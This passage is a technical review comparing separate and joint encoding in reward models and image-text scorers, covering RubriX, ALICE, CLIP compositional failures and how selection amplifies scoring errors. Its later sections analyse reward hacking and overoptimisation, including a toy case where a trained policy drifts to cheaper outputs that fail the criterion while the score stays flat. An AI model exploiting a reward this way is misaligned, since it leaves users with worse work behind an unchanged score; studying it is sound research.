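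The equivalent for a reward model would be to include the whole rubric in the response encoder's input. The response vector would then depend on the rubric, so adding a criterion would require encoding every response again. That would remove most of the saving over a joint judge that reads all the criteria at once.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the text that the option encoder received. The final model scored 83.2% on MMLU when the encoder received an option's full wording, such as "red, oxidative, slow contracting", but 47.6% when it received only the option's letter. The vectors' limited capacity can't explain the drop, because short vectors are enough to distinguish four letters and the request listed each option with its letter. The model apparently hadn't learned to put the letter of its choice into the request's vector.

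The final MetaEncoder is a dual encoder with 30 billion parameters, and OpenJev is a cross-encoder with 27 billion. They also differ in base model and training, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of encoding. MetaEncoder scored higher on MMLU-Pro, 67.1% to 57.2%, while OpenJev scored higher on the hard part of JevBench, a test for decision models, 76.6% to 68.5%.

Written reasoning can also affect accuracy, so comparing a separate scorer with a judge that writes out its reasoning would combine the effects of joint reading and reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues gave an early version of MetaEncoder the reasoning that its base model had written about each question, accuracy on MMMU, a set of questions with images, rose from 57% to 71%. It rose to 68% when they cut the final answer from the text.

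### Student answers and rubric levels

Exam questions often require knowledge that appears in neither the question nor the options. A criterion usually states what to look for, so the loss from separate encoding on MMLU-Pro may overstate the loss on criteria such as "mentions the penicillin allergy". But a response is much longer than an exam option, so its vector has to hold more information.

*ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to a rubric. Its benchmark contains 16,572 answers by German school students to 112 questions in mathematics and science. In the part that measures overall performance, a model chooses which of three level descriptions fits an answer. One question asks for two "the more … the more" statements about how to align a solar cell. An answer reaches level 1 with a statement about either the angle or the illuminated area, and level 2 with statements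 about both.

The main models are cross-encoders, which read the answer together with one level description at a time. Sun and colleagues also trained versions that encode the answer and the description separately, then multiply the two vectors entry by entry. They used the same six language models, training answers and loss for both designs.

In the tests, each design graded new answers to questions from the training set and answers to 22 questions outside it. Some models read only the answer and the level description. Others also read the question and a sample solution, which the separate design encoded together with the answer. The table shows macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 100 that gives each level equal weight, averaged over the six language models.

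| Test | Input besides the level description | Joint | Separate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answers | answer | 72.0 | 69.8 | −2.2 |
| New answers | answer, question and solution | 72.0 | 72.2 | +0.2 |
| New questions | answer | 63.7 | 57.2 | −6.5 |
| New questions | answer, question and solution | 63.9 | 62.0 | −1.9 |

Separate encoding is competitive on new answers to known questions. The model has trained on the same level descriptions and on many other answers to the same question, so it could learn which details matter. For a new question, the answer encoder has to preserve the details the rubric depends on without having seen that rubric.

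Giving the encoder the question and the sample solution along with the answer removes most of the loss on new questions. An encoder that reads only the answer may not have enough information to tell what the student was asked, whereas a joint model can infer this from the level description. The sample solution indicates much of what the rubric will reward, so the encoder can compare the answer with it and record the result. A reward model that encodes a response with its prompt and a reference answer could gain in the same way, as long as the reference answer covers what the criteria assess.

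The averages hide large differences between models. With the question and solution included, three of the six models did slightly better on new questions with separate encoding. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the best model under joint encoding, fell from 69.5 to 62.4. Sun and colleagues give a single result for each setting, so differences of one or two points could be due to chance.

The training loss mattered about as much as the encoding. The main models used a softmax loss, which compares the levels of a rubric with one another. Sun and colleagues also trained cross-encoders with a loss that treats each pair of answer and level separately. On new questions, this lowered the average by 3.7 points when the models were given only the answer and by 2.4 points when they were also given the question and solution. Neighbouring levels often overlap, since an answer that covers both the angle and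 the area also covers one of them, and a loss that doesn't compare levels does less to train the model to distinguish them.

Overall performance is also the part of ALICE where the rubric text matters least. Simpler models given the answer and the sample solution but no rubric averaged 62.9 on new questions, compared with 62.0 for separate encoding with the question and solution. The separately encoded level descriptions therefore added no measurable benefit there.

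The rubric text matters more in the part of ALICE that grades how well students use particular scientific concepts. Every cross-encoder that read only the answer and the rubric scored at least 50.9 on new questions there, while models without the rubric reached at most 49.3. Sun and colleagues didn't test separate encoding on that part, where it might score further below joint encoding.

### RubriX

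Paramasivam and Rajkumar apply CLM's formula to rubric levels. Here x stands for the conversation, response and criterion together, and ℓₖ for a separately encoded level description:

sₖ = 100 · cos(f(x), g(ℓₖ))

A softmax over the levels of the same rubric gives the probabilities pₖ. RubriX starts from Qwen3-8B and CLM's trained heads. Unlike CLM, it also adapts the language model by training small sets of additional weights.

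The training loss has two terms:

loss = −log p_y + λ · RPS

Here y is the correct level. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the correct level. RPS, the ranked probability score, also takes into account how far off the prediction is. For K levels, it is

RPS = 1/(K − 1) · Σₖ (Pₖ − Yₖ)²

The sum runs from k = 1 to K − 1. Pₖ is the predicted probability that the level is k or lower, and Yₖ is 1 if the correct level is k or lower and 0 otherwise. If the correct level is 5 out of 5, putting all the probability on level 4 gives an RPS of 0.25, and putting it all on level 1 gives 1. Because RPS is usually much smaller than the cross-entropy, λ changes during training to keep the average contributions of the two terms about equal.

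The training set has 34,261 examples and 2,284 criteria. Paramasivam and Rajkumar tested RubriX on 6,749 judgments whose criteria and level descriptions didn't occur in training. RubriX chose the right level in 75.4% of cases, compared with 57.1% for Jev and 49.8% for Qwen3-8B acting as a judge. Jev and Qwen3-8B both read the level descriptions together with the response.

This result doesn't mean that separate encoding is better, because RubriX had trained on rubrics like those in the test and neither judge had. The test rubrics came from the same sources as the training data, and about three-quarters of the judgments came from a single dataset. The Qwen judge has the same base model as RubriX but differs in both encoding and training. Training on similar rubrics evidently outweighed any loss from encoding the level descriptions separately, but the experiment can't measure that loss.

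### Rankings on human-labelled data

On benchmarks with human labels, RubriX mostly did worse than Jev. Jev's accuracy was 14.1 points higher on yes-or-no checklist items for legal answers and 11.6 points higher on SummEval, a set of news summaries. On five other sets, RubriX was less than 6 points behind.

For best-of-N, the order of the responses matters more than their exact scores. The table gives Spearman correlations between each judge's ranking and the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

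| Benchmark | Level descriptions | RubriX | Qwen3-8B judge | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | generic | 0.320 | 0.273 | 0.441 |
| SummEval | generic | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.541 |
| QAGS, facts in summaries | generic | 0.620 | 0.616 | 0.684 |
| ELLIPSE, learner essays | from the benchmark | 0.515 | 0.485 | 0.601 |
| BiGGen, varied tasks | written for each task | 0.434 | 0.527 | 0.526 |

On the legal answers, all three correlations were below 0.07.

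The largest difference within HealthBench is in hedging, which measures how well a response handles uncertainty. RubriX scored 0.154 and Jev 0.483. RubriX's weakness is more likely to come from the base model or the training than from separate encoding, because the Qwen judge also scored only 0.160, even though it read everything together. The level descriptions for HealthBench were also short generic texts for "met" and "not met", and everything specific was in the criterion, which RubriX reads with the response.

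BiGGen provides better evidence of a loss from separate encoding. It is the only one of these benchmarks with level descriptions written for each task, so the descriptions, which RubriX encodes separately, can contain facts that decide the verdict. It is also the only benchmark in the table on which RubriX ranked responses worse than the Qwen judge did, and RubriX did worse in all nine of BiGGen's categories.

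This pattern fits the limitation that Paramasivam and Rajkumar acknowledge in checking specific facts. However, BiGGen has only about four responses per task, and its rubrics may be less like RubriX's training data. Training a joint version on the same data would show which explanation is right.

### Latency and the length of the rubric

Storing the level vectors makes RubriX's speed independent of the rubric's length. Paramasivam and Rajkumar measured the time per judgment for an 800-token response, a 30-token criterion and five levels:

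| Length of each level description | RubriX, stored levels | Qwen3-8B judge | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | about 28 ms | 32 ms | 44 ms |
| 3,000 tokens | about 28 ms | 516 ms | 211 ms |

Jev's figures come from its online service, with an estimate of the network time subtracted.

When the level descriptions are short, RubriX is just 4 milliseconds faster than the Qwen judge, because nearly all the text is in the response. Most rubrics for reinforcement learning are closer to this case, since a criterion such as "advises the patient to call an ambulance" needs only short descriptions for "met" and "not met".

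The large savings apply to long rubrics that stay the same for many responses. The first time RubriX uses a rubric, encoding five levels of 3,000 tokens raises the time for that judgment to 423 milliseconds. Paramasivam and Rajkumar turned off the software feature that lets a model reuse its work on repeated text at the start of a prompt. A joint judge that reads the rubric before the response could also save some time with this feature.

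### A direct test on criteria

In the experiments on exam questions, student answers and rubrics, separate encoding works well when one side contains all the text that determines the correct judgment, as in BoolQ, ALICE with sample solutions, and the generic levels that RubriX used for HealthBench. It does worse when one side contains a requirement that the other side's encoder couldn't predict, as in MMLU-Pro, new questions in ALICE without sample solutions and, probably, BiGGen.

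None of these studies tests a dual encoder that judges whether a response meets a separately encoded criterion, the setup that would save a reward model the most computation. ALICE comes closest, but its answers are short, its language models have at most about 3 billion parameters, and its task is to choose between levels. A yes-or-no criterion has no competing level descriptions, so the score has to fall on the correct side of a threshold.

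A direct test would train two versions of one base model on the same responses and verdicts, one reading the response and the criterion together and the other reading them separately. Both would need the same training loss, equally well-tuned prompts, and test criteria that didn't occur in training. Results should be reported separately for criteria that name a fact, criteria that require a comparison with the prompt, and criteria that combine several requirements. The proofs and the retrieval experiments suggest that the accuracy lost by separate encoding should differ between these groups.

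Such a test would require fairly few resources. RubriX took 2.8 hours to train on a single H100 GPU, and more than three-quarters of its training examples come from public datasets.

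## Image-text models used as rewards

Developers have trained image generators for years on scores from both separate and joint encoding. The response is an image, and the criterion is usually the prompt, such as "a red car next to a blue dog". In text reward models, the response encoder normally reads the prompt too. A separate image encoder gets only the image, so it can't tell which objects, colours and positions matter.

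### From CLIP to a reward

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a dual encoder with one network for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on images and captions from the web. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, and lowered it between the image and other captions. As *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes, the CLIP reward for a generated image is the same similarity:

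reward(image, prompt) = cos(f(image), g(prompt))

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings by a constant and replaces negative values with zero. It requires no human ratings. It mainly measures whether the image and the prompt share content.

PickScore and HPSv2 keep CLIP's two encoders but fine-tune them on human comparisons of images for the same prompt. Preference models of this kind usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) also adopts. For a prompt c and images x₁ and x₂,

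P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(reward(x₂, c) − reward(x₁, c)))

Training maximizes the probability of the observed choices under this formula. People choose partly by looks, so the score mixes attractiveness with faithfulness to the prompt. All the prompt vectors can share a component that represents attractiveness, so an image can gain reward without matching its prompt any better.

### Scorers that read the image and the text together

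ImageReward learns from the same kind of comparisons. But it starts from BLIP, a model in which image and text features interact through cross-attention, as Hong, Kao and colleagues explain in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), uses a model that answers questions about images. It puts the prompt into the question "Does this figure show '…'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the model's probability of answering "Yes". VQAScore needs no human preference data.

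More recent reward models start from vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images as input. According to *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), developers commonly add a scoring head, as in text reward models, and the resulting models take substantial computing resources to run. *PromptEcho* (2026) describes a different method, VisionReward, which computes a score from answers to yes-or-no questions about an image, using learned weights to combine them.

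*GenAI-Bench* (2024) compares such scorers with human ratings of how well images match 1,600 prompts from professional designers. The table gives each scorer's correlation with those ratings and the share of image pairs that the scorer and the raters ranked the same way, counting ties.

| Scorer | Encoding | Trained on human preferences | Correlation | Pairs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | separate | no | 0.16 | 50.8% |
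| HPSv2 | separate | yes | 0.14 | 49.6% |
| PickScore | separate | yes | 0.35 | 57.1% |
| ImageReward | joint | yes | 0.35 | 56.6% |
| VQAScore | joint | no | 0.50 | 64.1% |

PickScore and ImageReward perform equally well, so joint reading alone doesn't explain VQAScore's lead. VQAScore also relies on a much more capable language model. The way of asking matters too, since Davidsonian Scene Graph, which splits the prompt into simpler questions for the same question-answering model, has a correlation of only 0.29. Splitting a requirement can therefore hurt if the separate questions lose the connection between its parts. For example, answering yes to both "Is there a car?" and "Is something red?" doesn't establish that the car is red.

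Choosing the image with the highest VQAScore out of three to nine candidates raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while choosing by CLIPScore often left the rating unchanged or lowered it.

### Tests of composition

In 2022, two benchmarks drew attention to CLIP's trouble with composition, or how the parts of a description fit together. Winoground pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. ARO swaps properties between objects, or swaps their roles in a relation. CLIP and similar models often performed near chance on both benchmarks, and the ARO study described such models as behaving like bags of words.

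Dual encoders still do badly on Winoground. Its strictest measure requires both correct image-caption pairs to score higher than both incorrect ones, which random scores achieve 16.7% of the time. Delisle and Perona (2026) found in *CompoSET* that even SigLIP-2, a recent model, reached 15.2%.

CompoSET is a more controlled test than Winoground, whose images come from different scenes, so a model may match them by the setting or other clues. CompoSET has 1,776 images from 80 scenes, each made by editing a single detail, such as the colour of a tin. The edits change 8% of the pixels on average. All 22 dual encoders scored below 16.7%. The best reached 13.9%, although it scored 49.5% on BiVLC, an older benchmark with different scenes.

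A score below chance doesn't mean that a model prefers the wrong pairing. Let the two images have vectors i and i′ and their captions t and t′. The correct pairs' total score exceeds that of the incorrect pairs by

(i · t + i′ · t′) − (i · t′ + i′ · t) = (i − i′) · (t − t′)

If the edit barely changes the encoder's output, this difference is close to zero. A small overall bias toward one caption or image is then enough to make the model fail, as on *NevIR*. The original and edited images have an average cosine similarity of 0.986 in CLIP's space, so their vectors are only about 0.17 apart. Delisle and Perona take the very low scores on swapped colours as evidence that the models systematically favour the wrong colour assignment, but a model that ignores the swap would also score close to zero.

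The loss is clearest with colours, where the encoders can often detect that a colour is present but not which object has it. When the edit changes one object's colour, they pass between 17% and 52% of the cases. When it swaps the colours of two objects, 21 of the 22 encoders pass at most 5.8%. They also do poorly on counts, spatial relations and most actions. Most encoders do slightly worse with longer captions, even when the edited phrase stays the same.

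Joint reading can help but doesn't guarantee success. On 200 of the CompoSET cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.0% and 13.0%. These models chose between two options in a prompt, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with those of the dual encoders. More capable models have appeared since, so 42.5% isn't the current limit of joint reading. *Auto-Comp* (2026) reports that vision-language models were over 88% accurate on swaps between two objects but did much worse on another binding test in which properties repeat.

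### The geometric argument about CLIP

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that better training can't solve these problems. They claim that if a CLIP-like space represents basic image content, it can't also represent which property belongs to which object, spatial relations or negation. Both encoders may assign any vectors of length one, so the argument concerns the geometry of the space and not a particular network. For colours, it has three steps:

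1. An image of a car and a dog should be close to "car" and "dog" and far from every other object. Kang and colleagues choose the vector that maximises the two wanted similarities minus all the unwanted ones. If the vectors of all objects roughly cancel out, the best choice points in the direction of i(car) + i(dog).
2. An image of a red car should stay close to other images of cars but also be closer to "red". They therefore write its vector as (1 − δ) · i(car) + p · t(red), where t(red) is the text vector for "red", and δ is small.
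3. If cars and dogs are equally close to "red", p is the same for both, and likewise q for "blue". The vector for an image of a red car and a blue dog then points in the direction of

(1 − δ) · (i(car) + i(dog)) + p · t(red) + q · t(blue)

Exchanging the colours leaves this sum unchanged, so the two scenes have the same vector.

The first two steps assume more than the task requires. An image's vector only has to be closer to the vectors of objects it contains than to those of objects it doesn't, and many vectors satisfy that besides the one that maximises the chosen sum. "Red" also doesn't have to shift every object's vector in the same direction. Suppose the vectors have one large entry for each object and one small entry for each combination of object and colour. The image of a red car and a blue dog then has small entries for "red car" and "blue dog", while the image with the colours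 swapped has them for "blue car" and "red dog". The two images therefore have different vectors, and images of the same object stay close together.

Lo (2026) proves a more general result in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*. For scenes with up to k objects, vectors with 2k dimensions are enough to score each image's exact caption above every other caption by some margin, and to score the objects in the image above all other objects. Any impossibility result therefore needs an additional assumption, as with the limits based on sign-rank.

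Lo's conditions don't include negation, but Kang and colleagues' argument about negation has a similar weakness. They require "not x" to be further from "x" than from any other text, and two negated texts to be closer to each other than the corresponding plain texts are. If the objects' vectors are perpendicular, both requirements can be met by making "not x" a direction shared by all negated texts minus a small multiple of the vector for "x". Kang and colleagues instead conclude that the vector for "not x" must be the exact opposite of the vector for "x". That would violate the second requirement, because reversing two vectors leaves their similarity the same.

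Measurements also contradict the claim that scenes with swapped properties share a vector. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear classifiers trained on either CLIP's image embeddings or its text embeddings could identify which property belonged to which object. At least part of the problem therefore lies in comparing the image with the text, not in encoding them.

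### Why ordinary training rewards binding so little

Lo's explanation is that the training objective does little to teach CLIP binding. CLIP learns to tell an image's caption from the captions of other images. Very few of those contain the same words with the colours swapped, so the model can nearly always pick the right caption by recognising the words.

Let π be the share of training comparisons in which the wrong caption is a deliberate swap, and π′ the share in which it happens to contain the same words by chance. Lo proves that a scorer that ignores the pairing loses at most

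(π + π′) · log 2

plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. If both shares together are 1 in 10,000, ignoring the pairing costs at most about 0.00007 in training loss. Any scorer trained with this loss faces the same limit, including a joint one. A larger network doesn't change how rarely the training data requires binding.

Keeping paraphrases close together also limits how far apart an encoder can place swapped captions. If both captions have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ with a neutral list of the same words, their vectors can be at most 2√(2δ) apart. This distance also limits how much their scores can differ for any image. Lo measured the text encoders of 18 models on caption pairs with two objects and two colours. Each model's average distance between swapped captions was only 25% to 35% of the maximum, so keeping paraphrases close can't be the main cause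 of failure.

### Harder negatives and richer captions

One remedy is to add swapped captions to the training data as hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. NegCLIP, which does this, used the largest share of the available distance in Lo's measurements. Lo notes that it also differs from other fine-tuned models in its data and in how many weights the fine-tuning changed.

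Kang and colleagues instead propose changing the comparison. Like LITE, the late-interaction design by Ji and colleagues, their method uses a small network to score a table of similarities, in their case between text tokens and image patches. They replace the table's rows for words such as "left of" with fixed patterns. The table below gives accuracy in percent. It includes two sizes of CLIP because the two remedies started from different sizes.

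| Test | Chance | CLIP B/32 | NegCLIP | CLIP B/16 | CLIP B/16, learned comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped properties, from ARO | 50.0 | 61.3 | 72.4 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| WhatsUp, positions | 25.0 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 30.5 | 63.7 |
| NegBench, negation | 25.0 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 41.5 | 48.6 |

Hard negatives helped with the kind of change used in training, hardly affected positions and came with a lower score on negation. On CompoSET, where the image changes too, NegCLIP scored 7.0%, compared with 4.4% for the CLIP model of the same size. The learned comparison improved scores on all three tests, most of all on positions. Its training data contained examples of each kind of change, but the data alone doesn't explain the gain. When Kang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the synthetic version of that data, or trained a small network to compare CLIP's single vectors, accuracy on WhatsUp stayed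 at about 25%.

Captions can matter as much as model size. DreamLIP trains a dual encoder with detailed captions and matches several parts of each caption to the image. It scored 13.7% on CompoSET, almost as high as the best model, despite much less training data. On exchanged colours it scored 18.6%, while no other model exceeded 5.8%. Joint models often have better captions as well as a larger language model, so comparing them with the original CLIP overstates the effect of joint reading. *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that many VLMs use the image encoder of a dual encoder. They may therefore miss the same details as that encoder, while avoiding the loss from reducing the image to one vector.

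### CLIP rewards for robots

In robot learning, the image shows the current state and the text describes the goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP this way without training it on the tasks. In simple simulated environments, CLIP's scores correlated strongly with the true rewards. Agents learned most of the attempted tasks with little or no change to the prompts, and larger CLIP models gave much better rewards.

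The correlation was strongest with a correction that uses a second text to describe the ordinary state. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the second text could be "a humanoid robot". The correction gives less weight to parts of the image vector unrelated to the difference between the two texts, such as the background. This kind of task hardly tests binding, because the goal involves only one body and one pose.

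CLIP can reuse image vectors only when there are several goals, so with a single goal it takes little compute mainly because it is small. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) used an unmodified CLIP model to train one agent on thousands of goals. Earlier projects had fine-tuned CLIP on videos of the game Minecraft, and one of them, CLIP4MC, combined the model's score with a reward for completing the task.

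### Training image generators on each kind of reward

CLIP can be a useful reward despite its weakness on composition. *RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained four image generators with several rewards, keeping the reinforcement-learning set-up for each generator the same. The table gives the results on GenEval, which uses object detectors to check whether the image matches the requested objects, counts, colours and positions.

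| Reward | Encoding | Phi3 | Qwen2.5 | Qwen-Image | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 76.2 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| CLIPScore | separate | 80.9 | 56.7 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| HPSv2 | separate | 80.4 | 55.6 | 79.4 | 80.2 |
| UnifiedReward | joint | 80.0 | 57.3 | 81.7 | 82.8 |
| LLaVA-Reward | joint | 76.4 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 82.5 |
| Rubric judge | joint | 84.7 | 60.1 | 90.9 | 89.7 |

CLIPScore beat UnifiedReward on three of the four generators and LLaVA-Reward on all four, although both process the image and the prompt together. LLaVA-Reward's results for Qwen2.5 are identical to the untrained model's in nearly every category, so that run may not have worked. CLIPScore even improved the assignment of colours to objects, raising FLUX's score on that part of GenEval from 59% to 67%.

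A reward can only favour some of the images that the generator produces, so if most of the bad images lack an object or a colour altogether, a score that detects whether these are present will rank the images correctly. It fails only when the competing images contain the same things in different arrangements.

The rubric judge did best in every case but one, raising FLUX's colour score to 80%. It is a commercial VLM, o4-mini, which gives a yes or no for each of ten criteria written for the prompt. Its lead could come from the larger model, the separate criteria or reading the image and criterion together, and the experiment doesn't show which. The judge made mistakes when counting objects in poor images. The exception was counting with Qwen2.5, the weakest generator, where the judge brought no improvement and CLIPScore raised the score from 25.0% to 27.5%.

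McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, found a clearer benefit from joint reading. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore, on a VLM's answer to whether the image matches its caption, or on a weighted sum of both. PickScore reached 23.76, higher than with any other training method they compared, but training on it did little to improve an independent measure of prompt alignment. The VLM reward did much better on that measure, and the weighted sum was more reliable still, reaching 84.25.

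The measure of human preference, HPSv2, gave the opposite result, with PickScore ahead of the VLM reward. But HPSv2 is also a CLIP model trained on preferences, so it may share PickScore's errors. The two rewards also measured different things, since PickScore was trained to predict what people prefer and the VLM reward was based on a question about the caption. CLIPScore would have been a fairer comparison for the VLM reward.

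McAllister and colleagues also found that adding up separate VLM scores worked better than asking about several goals in one question. The goal easiest to judge tended to dominate the combined question. In contrast, the language-model judge used by Gunjal and colleagues did best when it read the whole rubric at once.

Joint rewards also miss some aspects of image quality. Hong and colleagues trained the generator Janus-Pro in two separate runs, one using HPSv2 as the reward and the other using a joint reward, a multimodal language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt. Each run improved its own kind of measure, while others got worse. The HPSv2 run produced striking colours but lost accuracy in the requested objects and relations, and its scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. The joint-reward run produced simpler scenes with lower aesthetic scores.

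On WISE, a separate benchmark, the difference was smaller. Consistency with the prompt rose from 0.242 before training to 0.296 with HPSv2 and 0.321 with the joint reward. Training with either reward also produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs. Hong and colleagues tested whether the rewards scored intact images higher than distorted ones, using 202 pairs. Counting each tie as half correct, HPSv2 was right on 53% of pairs and the joint reward on 56%, with ties on 149 pairs. ImageReward was right on 68%. Encoding the prompt and image together doesn't help a reward model detect defects it hasn't learned to detect.

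Preference training can also weaken a joint model. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that HPSv3 had much poorer visual understanding than the VLM it was fine-tuned from. In *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), HPSv3 favoured attractive images that didn't follow the prompt. PickScore, which encodes the image and prompt separately, has a similar problem. In *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training raised PickScore from 21.7 to about 22.8 but tended to reduce image quality.

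Optimising a CLIP-based score doesn't always harm other measures, though. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) adjusts how a generator produces each image, without retraining the generator. On all three generators, the method had the highest VQAScore of those tested when the target was CLIPScore. When the target was PickScore, it also improved CLIPScore, HPSv2 and VQAScore.

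Developers now combine the two kinds of reward. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses PickScore and a newer preference model trained on about 5 million human votes to reward general quality. Separate scores reward requested content and penalise unwanted additions, and a further penalty targets known ways of exploiting the reward. This design can use a fast CLIP-based score for what it measures well, without relying on it to check every detail of the prompt.

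## What selection and training do to scoring errors

PickScore agrees with people on more pairs of images than CLIPScore does, yet training a generator on PickScore can still reduce image quality. This can happen because accuracy on a test set counts every error equally, whereas best-of-N and reinforcement learning favour the responses with the highest scores. A scoring error therefore changes what the policy produces only if it affects which responses score highest.

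### Three scorers with the same accuracy

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scorer reports the quality plus random noise, which is independent of the quality and has the same distribution. Let m be the expected value of the highest of N draws from this distribution. For the response with the highest score,

expected score = √2 · m

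expected quality = m / √2

With 16 responses, m is 1.77, so the winner has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25. With 256 responses, m is 2.83, the expected score is 4.00 and the expected quality is 2.00, so quality rises by half as much as the score. Random noise makes selection less effective, but expected quality never falls as N grows.

This scorer puts 75% of random pairs in the right order. Two very different scorers have the same accuracy. One reverses the order of the worse half of all responses and makes no other mistakes, and the other does the same to the better half. Each misorders a pair only when both responses are in the half it reverses, which happens a quarter of the time.

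| Scorer | Pairs in the right order | Quality, best of 16 | Quality, best of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise | 75% | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| Reverses the worse half | 75% | 1.77 | 2.83 |
| Reverses the better half | 75% | 0.15 | 0.01 |

If a scorer reverses the ranking of the worse half of responses, the quality of the selected response barely changes, because the winner nearly always comes from the better half. If it reverses the better half, the highest score goes to the response just above the median. Selection still helps at first, since this scorer can reject bad responses, and the expected quality reaches 0.47 with three candidates. As the pool grows further, the expected quality falls back towards 0 while the score keeps rising, which is known as overoptimisation.

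Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive the equivalent for reinforcement learning. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy, and β sets its strength. The ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If scores and true quality both run evenly from 0 to 1, the expected quality is

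∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β · (e^(1/β) − 1))

where q(u) is the true quality of a response with score u. At β = 0.1, the highest score carries about 22,000 times the weight of the lowest, so mistakes near the bottom hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a scorer which ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible result as the pressure increases.

The derivation assumes that responses of equal quality always get equal scores, so it leaves out random noise. It also leaves out the error one would expect from separate encoding, where a good and a bad response get the same score because their vectors don't record the difference.

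### A scorer that counts features

The criterion "(A or B) and (C or D)" produces such an error because no weighted sum of the four features can judge it correctly. As before, A and B are the two forms of the dose, and C and D are the two phone numbers. With equal weights, the sum is only a count of how many features are present.

Six different letters contain exactly two of the features, and all six score 2. Four pair a dose with a phone number and meet the criterion, and the other two fail it. A policy that writes all six equally often meets the criterion 4/6 of the time.

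Now suppose that the dose is easy to include because it is in the patient's note, while a phone number takes effort to find. Each form of the dose costs 1 unit and each phone number costs 2. The letter with two forms of the dose then costs 2, the four good letters cost 3 each, and the letter with two phone numbers costs 4. If training shrinks the probability of a letter by a factor of e^(−t) for each unit of cost, where t increases during training, then

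success rate = 4 / (4 + eᵗ + e⁻ᵗ)

| t | Success rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 2 |
| 1 | 56% | 2 |
| 2 | 35% | 2 |
| 4 | 7% | 2 |

The success rate goes to 0, and a developer who watches only the score sees no change.

A policy that is free to include all four features avoids this harm, because any three meet the criterion and all four earn the highest count. If each feature adds one point to the reward, the policy gains by including every feature whose penalty is less than a point. The harm arises when the penalty is less than a point for the dose and more than a point for the phone number, or when a length limit leaves room for only two features.

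A scorer that gave one point per clause would not make the policy look up the phone number in that situation either, because the effort would still outweigh the point it earned. The policy would write one form of the dose and stop, but the letter would score 1 out of 2, so the failure would be visible. To change the behaviour, the reward for meeting the whole criterion has to outweigh the combined effort of providing the dose and the phone number.

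Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, propose a general account of this kind of failure, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. It holds that an evaluator compresses many aspects of quality into one score, so different behaviours receive the same score, and optimisation then moves the policy towards those that are easier to produce. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument could receive the same score. The hypothesis applies to any evaluator, including one that reads everything together.

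### Choosing between coding runs

Panchal's comparison of joint and separate reading includes a test of best-of-N selection. A coding agent had attempted each of 100 software problems about eight times, and hidden tests determined which attempts worked. Every problem had at least one successful and one failed attempt, so a perfect selector would solve all 100. Choosing at random would solve 54.9 on average.

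The frozen Qwen3-8B judge read the problem and the recent part of a run, then estimated the probability that the tests would pass. Panchal trained FunDM to reproduce these probabilities. Other selectors scored each action separately and combined the scores into one for the whole run. They learned to recognise the actions of successful runs from the preceding text. The last column shows how often a successful run outscored a failed run on the same problem.

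| Selector | Reading | Training for this task | Problems solved | Successful run scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B judge | joint | none | 74 | 76% |
| FunDM | joint | judge's probabilities | 74.6 | 77% |
| Earlier FunDM head | joint | actions | 61.0 | 55% |
| Earlier FunDM head with an extra layer | joint | actions | 57.8 | 53% |
| CLM, fine-tuned | separate | actions | 58.2 | 58% |
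| New heads of CLM's shape | separate | actions | 52.0 | 55% |
| CLM as released | separate | none | 44.0 | 46% |

Joint reading alone may not explain the gap between 74 problems and the 52 to 58 of the trained separate scorers. Panchal cautions that the inputs, the training signal and the way of scoring a run all differed. The two earlier FunDM heads read jointly but learned from actions, and they did about as well as the separate scorers. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from judging the run as a whole, using a capable model's judgment, instead of adding up scores for single actions.

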